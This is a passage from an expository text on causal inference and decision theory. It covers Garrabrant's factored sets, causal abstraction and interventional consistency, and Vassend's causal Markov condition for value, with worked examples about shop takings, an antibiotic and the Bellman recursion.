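3. By the same reasoning, the received bit's history contains every factor in the difference's history. The difference isn't constant, so it has at least one factor, which the sent bit lacks.

The sent bit is therefore strictly before the received one. Mayer extends the argument to structural causal models. If X and Y are numeric variables and X is independent of X + Y, then X is an ancestor of Y, again assuming that the independence is not a coincidence.

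That assumption plays the same role as faithfulness in ordinary discovery algorithms, and it can fail in the same way. If the sender chooses 0 and 1 equally often, the difference is independent of both bits, and the argument would put each bit strictly before the other. The inference also requires the line to corrupt zeros and ones at the same rate. If the line corrupts ones more often, the difference depends on the sent bit too, and the argument doesn't apply.

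Two fair coin flips and a third variable recording whether they match pose a similar problem. Factored sets can represent the independences among these variables no better than DAGs can. Garrabrant considers this a major obstacle to one hoped-for use of factored sets, inferring the "causal" order of mathematical facts from a reasoner's uncertainty about them. Functional decision theory would need something like that order to intervene on the output of a computation.

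Garrabrant also defines observation without using an information arc. An agent can act as if it observes that an event holds if its choice is structurally independent of the event and makes no difference to anything the agent cares about when the event doesn't hold. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the agent doesn't observe the million in this sense, because whether the million is there depends on what the agent would do on seeing it.

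The theory doesn't determine which factors to use. Every distribution has a trivial model with a single factor, and many have several other models. Garrabrant left open whether an algorithm can always determine if a given order in time follows from a given list of independences. Mayer has since extended the main theorem to infinite sets of states, though it remains unclear how to treat continuous-time processes.

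### What it means to set a total

A factored space has no general counterpart of Pearl's $do$. One can change a factor and leave the others alone, but there is no unique way to change a variable that depends on several factors. To make two coins match, one could turn over either of them. Likewise, one could raise a shop's total takings by 100 in many ways.

In Garrabrant's account, this vagueness is harmless if nothing of interest depends on the details. The bonus depends only on the total, so it doesn't matter which day the extra sales happen. But suppose the shop also pays 50 in overtime if Monday's takings exceed 500. Then there is no single answer to what overtime would cost if the total were 1,000, since it would cost 50 if Monday's takings were 600 and nothing if they were 400.

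Causal abstraction is an older approach to the same difficulty. It uses two structural causal models, one detailed and one coarse. One function, $\tau$, translates detailed states into coarse ones, and another, $\omega$, translates interventions. As *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) explains, intervening in the detailed model and then translating the result should give the same answer as translating the intervention and carrying it out in the coarse model:

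$$\tau\big(P(\text{detailed} \mid do(i))\big) = P\big(\text{coarse} \mid do(\omega(i))\big).$$

*Causal Abstraction Learning based on the Semantic Embedding Principle* (2025) calls this interventional consistency. A coarse model with one variable for total takings meets the condition if the bonus is the only outcome. The model fails if overtime is also an outcome, because the two ways of taking 1,000 become the same coarse intervention but have different results.

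*Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) points out that one common definition of abstraction requires only that the mapping cover all the coarse variables, not that it be consistent. One therefore has to measure separately how far the two routes diverge. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) examines such measures of error. If the coarse model predicts overtime of 25 for a total of 1,000, it is wrong by 25 in both cases.

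*Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) shows how to build a coarse model even when the translation discards details that matter, by reconstructing the missing inputs. For the shop, this would mean specifying how a total of 1,000 usually divides between the days. The coarse prediction would then be right on average, but not for a manager planning a Monday promotion. Jørgensen and colleagues add that a coarse model can meet a strict definition of abstraction and still make wrong predictions about real actions, even when the detailed model's predictions are right.

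Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that researchers keep the two models separate because no faithful DAG could contain both sets of variables. Their own framework puts the gas's temperature and its particles' energies in a single space, where one can ask whether a coarse variable is independent of a detailed one. An engineer can't use it to predict what would happen if she set the temperature. She can use a causal abstraction for that, but only if she already has two models and a translation between them that is accurate enough for the actions she is considering.

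### Value that flows from effects to causes

The utility in an influence diagram is often the sum of several utility nodes. The modeller usually decides which nodes to add up by asking the decision maker about her preferences. Vassend (2026) argues in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* that causal knowledge should guide this choice. For example, a headache pill is worth more to someone with a headache because she believes it relieves headaches. If she learned that the pill has no effect, its value should no longer depend on whether she has a headache.

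Vassend defines the value of $x$ given $y$ as a difference:

$$u(x \mid y) = u(x, y) - u(y).$$

If symptom relief has a utility of 10, and relief together with having taken an antibiotic has a utility of 15, then the utility of having taken the antibiotic given relief is the difference, 5. Conditional probability is a ratio, but a ratio of utilities would depend on the scale's zero point, which is arbitrary. Vassend proves that, under mild assumptions, only the difference avoids such problems. This definition requires utilities for incomplete descriptions, such as relief with everything else left open, whereas Savage assigned utilities only to consequences.

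The causal Markov condition for value states that, given its direct effects, a variable's value does not depend on any other variables except its causes. In symbols,

$$u(x \mid c, n) = u(x \mid c),$$

where $c$ gives the values of the variable's children and $n$ the values of any other variables that are not its ancestors. The condition mirrors the one for probability:

| | Probability | Value |
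|---|---|---|
| What screens a variable off | its parents | its children |
| From what | its non-descendants | its non-ancestors |
| What the graph must include | every common cause | every common effect |
| How the whole breaks up | a product of terms $P(x_i \mid \text{parents})$ | a sum of terms $u(x_i \mid \text{children})$ |

One can find which variables are irrelevant to each other's value by reversing every arrow in the graph and applying d-separation. This works because value independence has the four properties of irrelevance that Verma and Pearl used in their proof.

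### The antibiotic

In Vassend's main example, an antibiotic can relieve a patient's symptoms but can also cause an adverse reaction. A risk factor makes the reaction more likely. Relief and reaction both affect the length of the patient's hospital stay and her later welfare, and the length of stay also affects her welfare.

The antibiotic's children are relief and reaction. If we know whether the patient got relief and whether she had a reaction, the condition implies that the risk factor makes no further difference to the value of having given her the drug. That seems right, because the risk factor matters only because it makes a reaction more likely.

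The risk factor can still matter to the decision. Suppose a reaction lowers utility by 30 and has probability 0.4 with the risk factor and 0.05 without it. The expected loss is then 12 with the risk factor and 1.5 without it, and this difference may well determine whether to give the drug. The doctor still needs the probabilities because the condition restricts conditional values, not expected utilities.

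The graph must also include every common effect. If it left out the reaction, the risk factor would seem to change the antibiotic's value for no reason. Vassend gives the example of orange juice and a medicine, whose values seem unrelated until one learns that taking them together has a nasty side effect.

### How a sum of utility nodes follows

Take any variable without parents, and call it $X_1$. By the definition of conditional value,

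$$u(x_1, \dots, x_n) = u(x_1 \mid x_2, \dots, x_n) + u(x_2, \dots, x_n).$$

None of the other variables is an ancestor of $X_1$, so one can drop all of them except its children from the first term. Doing the same with the remaining variables gives

$$u(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \sum_i u(x_i \mid x_{\text{ch}(i)}),$$

where $\text{ch}(i)$ stands for the children of $X_i$. In an influence diagram, each term that isn't always zero becomes a utility node, with arrows from the variable and its children. Vassend's full antibiotic graph has eight variables. If each has two values, a complete table of utilities has $2^8 = 256$ entries, while the separate terms need 42.

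In Vassend's illustration, high welfare is worth 100, a long stay −10, relief 10 and a reaction −30, and taking the antibiotic is worth 5 if the patient gets relief and has no reaction. A patient who takes the antibiotic, gets relief, has no reaction, avoids a long stay and has high welfare therefore has a total of $100 + 10 + 5 = 115$.

If the causal graph changes, only some terms need revising. Suppose doctors prevent all adverse reactions with another drug. This removes the arrows into Reaction, so only the terms for Reaction's former parents change. Vassend now gives the antibiotic a value of 2 given relief, and the total falls by 3 to 112. The numbers are only illustrative, but it is unclear why the outcome should be worth less when the patient's treatment, relief, stay and welfare are the same as before and she has no reaction in either case. In Savage's theory, the utility of a consequence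 doesn't depend on which causal graph produced it.

The condition is more helpful with the wildcatter who has 75 in the bank and goes bankrupt if she pays for both a test and a dry hole. Her utilities for the fee and the dry hole can't be added together because the graph leaves out bankruptcy, their common effect. They can be added once the graph includes a node for it.

### The link to the Bellman recursion

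The Bellman recursion is the rule behind dynamic programming. In its simplest form, the value of a sequence of states is the reward in the current state plus the value of the remaining sequence. Vassend obtains this as a special case. If the graph is a chain of states over time, each state's only child is the next state. If the value of a state given the next one doesn't depend on what the next one is, call it the reward $r$. The sum then becomes

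$$u(x_t, \dots, x_T) = r(x_t) + u(x_{t+1}, \dots, x_T).$$

For the owner of a machine, this means adding up the monthly profits. If a state's value depends on its successor, as when a month of training is worth more if a race follows, the general sum still applies, but the simple recursion doesn't. Vassend's version contains only utilities, so to choose whether to service the machine, the owner must also average over the possible outcomes and maximise over her options.

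### When people care how an outcome came about

Many people care about the history of an outcome as well as the outcome itself. Vassend says the condition allows for this because it doesn't require a variable's ancestors to be irrelevant to its value. A strict consequentialist would presumably want that stronger requirement. Vassend thinks even someone who judges acts by their motives can accept the condition, because a motive is a cause of the act.

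The example of the man who was offered stolen money is a good test of the condition. The variable Source represents whether his money is honest or stolen, and it has an arrow into Wealth. If he enjoys wealth less when it is stolen, his preferences meet the condition, because Wealth is a child of Source and one utility node can depend on both.

Suppose he may use the money to buy a house, so that the graph is Source → Wealth → House. Given that he is rich, a house is worth 20 to him if the money was honestly obtained but only 5 if it was stolen, because he would then hate living in it. Value independence is symmetric, so if Source affects the value of House given Wealth, then House affects the value of Source given Wealth. The condition rules this out because House is neither an ancestor nor a child of Source. An outcome's history can therefore affect its value in fewer ways than Vassend's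 remark suggests, since a remote cause must be irrelevant to that value once the step in between is known.

Vassend would probably reply that the graph is incomplete. If the man would feel guilty in the house, guilt is a common effect of Source and House, and adding it to the graph solves the problem. But the man might object to living in a house bought with stolen money even if he never found out, in which case there is no guilt to add. One could still add a variable for "house bought with stolen money" and give it a value of −15. Source and House determine this variable exactly, so it restates them just as a total restates its parts. The condition rules out hardly any preferences if a modeller may always add such variables, but if only real effects count, it rules out a preference that many decent people have.
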